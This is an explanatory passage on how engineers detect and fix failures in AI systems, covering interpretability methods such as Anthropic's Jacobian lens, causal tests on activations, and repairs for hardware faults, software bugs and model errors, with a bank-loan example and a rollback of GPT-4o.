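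Anthropic's Jacobian lens identifies concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add so much noise that they spoil the average. Their newer version groups similar activations, calculates a separate table for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. In their tests, it more reliably found the intermediate ideas the model used in its reasoning, but they present the work as preliminary.

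Finding a concept in a model's activations doesn't prove that the concept caused the decision. A loan model might represent an applicant's age without using it. A researcher can test this by changing the activations that represent age and running the rest of the model. If the decision changes, those activations affect it, although the change may also have altered information other than age.

Tools that explain a model's decision also don't show whether the decision was right. A researcher might find that a model refused a loan because of a large debt, but would still need to know whether such borrowers repay. According to Lindsey, tools that translate internal activity into text already support monitors that Anthropic uses in production. These tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

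### What engineers can repair

Operators can often limit the harm before they know the exact cause. ByteDance resumes training once it has removed a suspicious group of machines, and OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o within days. A permanent repair depends on the cause:

| | Hardware fault | Implementation fault | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual repair | Replace the chip and rerun the affected work | Correct the software and redeploy it | Retrain the model, or change its inputs, prompt or decision rule |
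| How to check the repair | Compare with a healthy chip | Compare with a trusted implementation or the written specification | Test on new labelled cases and repeat older tests |
| Main remaining risk | Damaged data or weights may still be in use | The correction may expose another bug | Other behaviour may change |

Restarting a faulty machine does not reliably repair it. After Lei and colleagues restarted a GPU with a memory fault, it passed every offline test, but the same fault returned a month later.

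After replacing a chip, engineers also have to find out how far the corruption spread. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if a GPU visibly disturbs the loss in only one of 10,000 steps, at least ten saved copies of the model may be damaged before anyone notices. Restarting from the latest copy would preserve the damage, so engineers have to go back to one saved before the fault.

A software correction should make the output match the specification, so engineers know what result to expect. But it can still cause errors elsewhere. For example, Anthropic exposed the bug in approximate top-k when it corrected a rounding problem and removed the workaround for it.

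Fixing a model error can help some people and harm others. If the bank lowers the debt weight enough to approve all 400 applicants in its experiment, it corrects 120 wrong refusals but approves 280 people who will default. If it instead asks about the type of debt and approves only applicants with student loans, it corrects 60 wrong refusals and approves 20 people who will default. The second repair is more precise but leaves the other 60 wrong refusals uncorrected.

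Developers usually can't predict all the effects of retraining a neural network. Ma and colleagues found that even training on the same examples in a different order can change many answers. After a repair, developers therefore need to rerun their wider tests as well as the cases that failed. Those tests can still miss a new problem nobody thought to measure, as OpenAI's tests did when the company changed GPT-4o's training.
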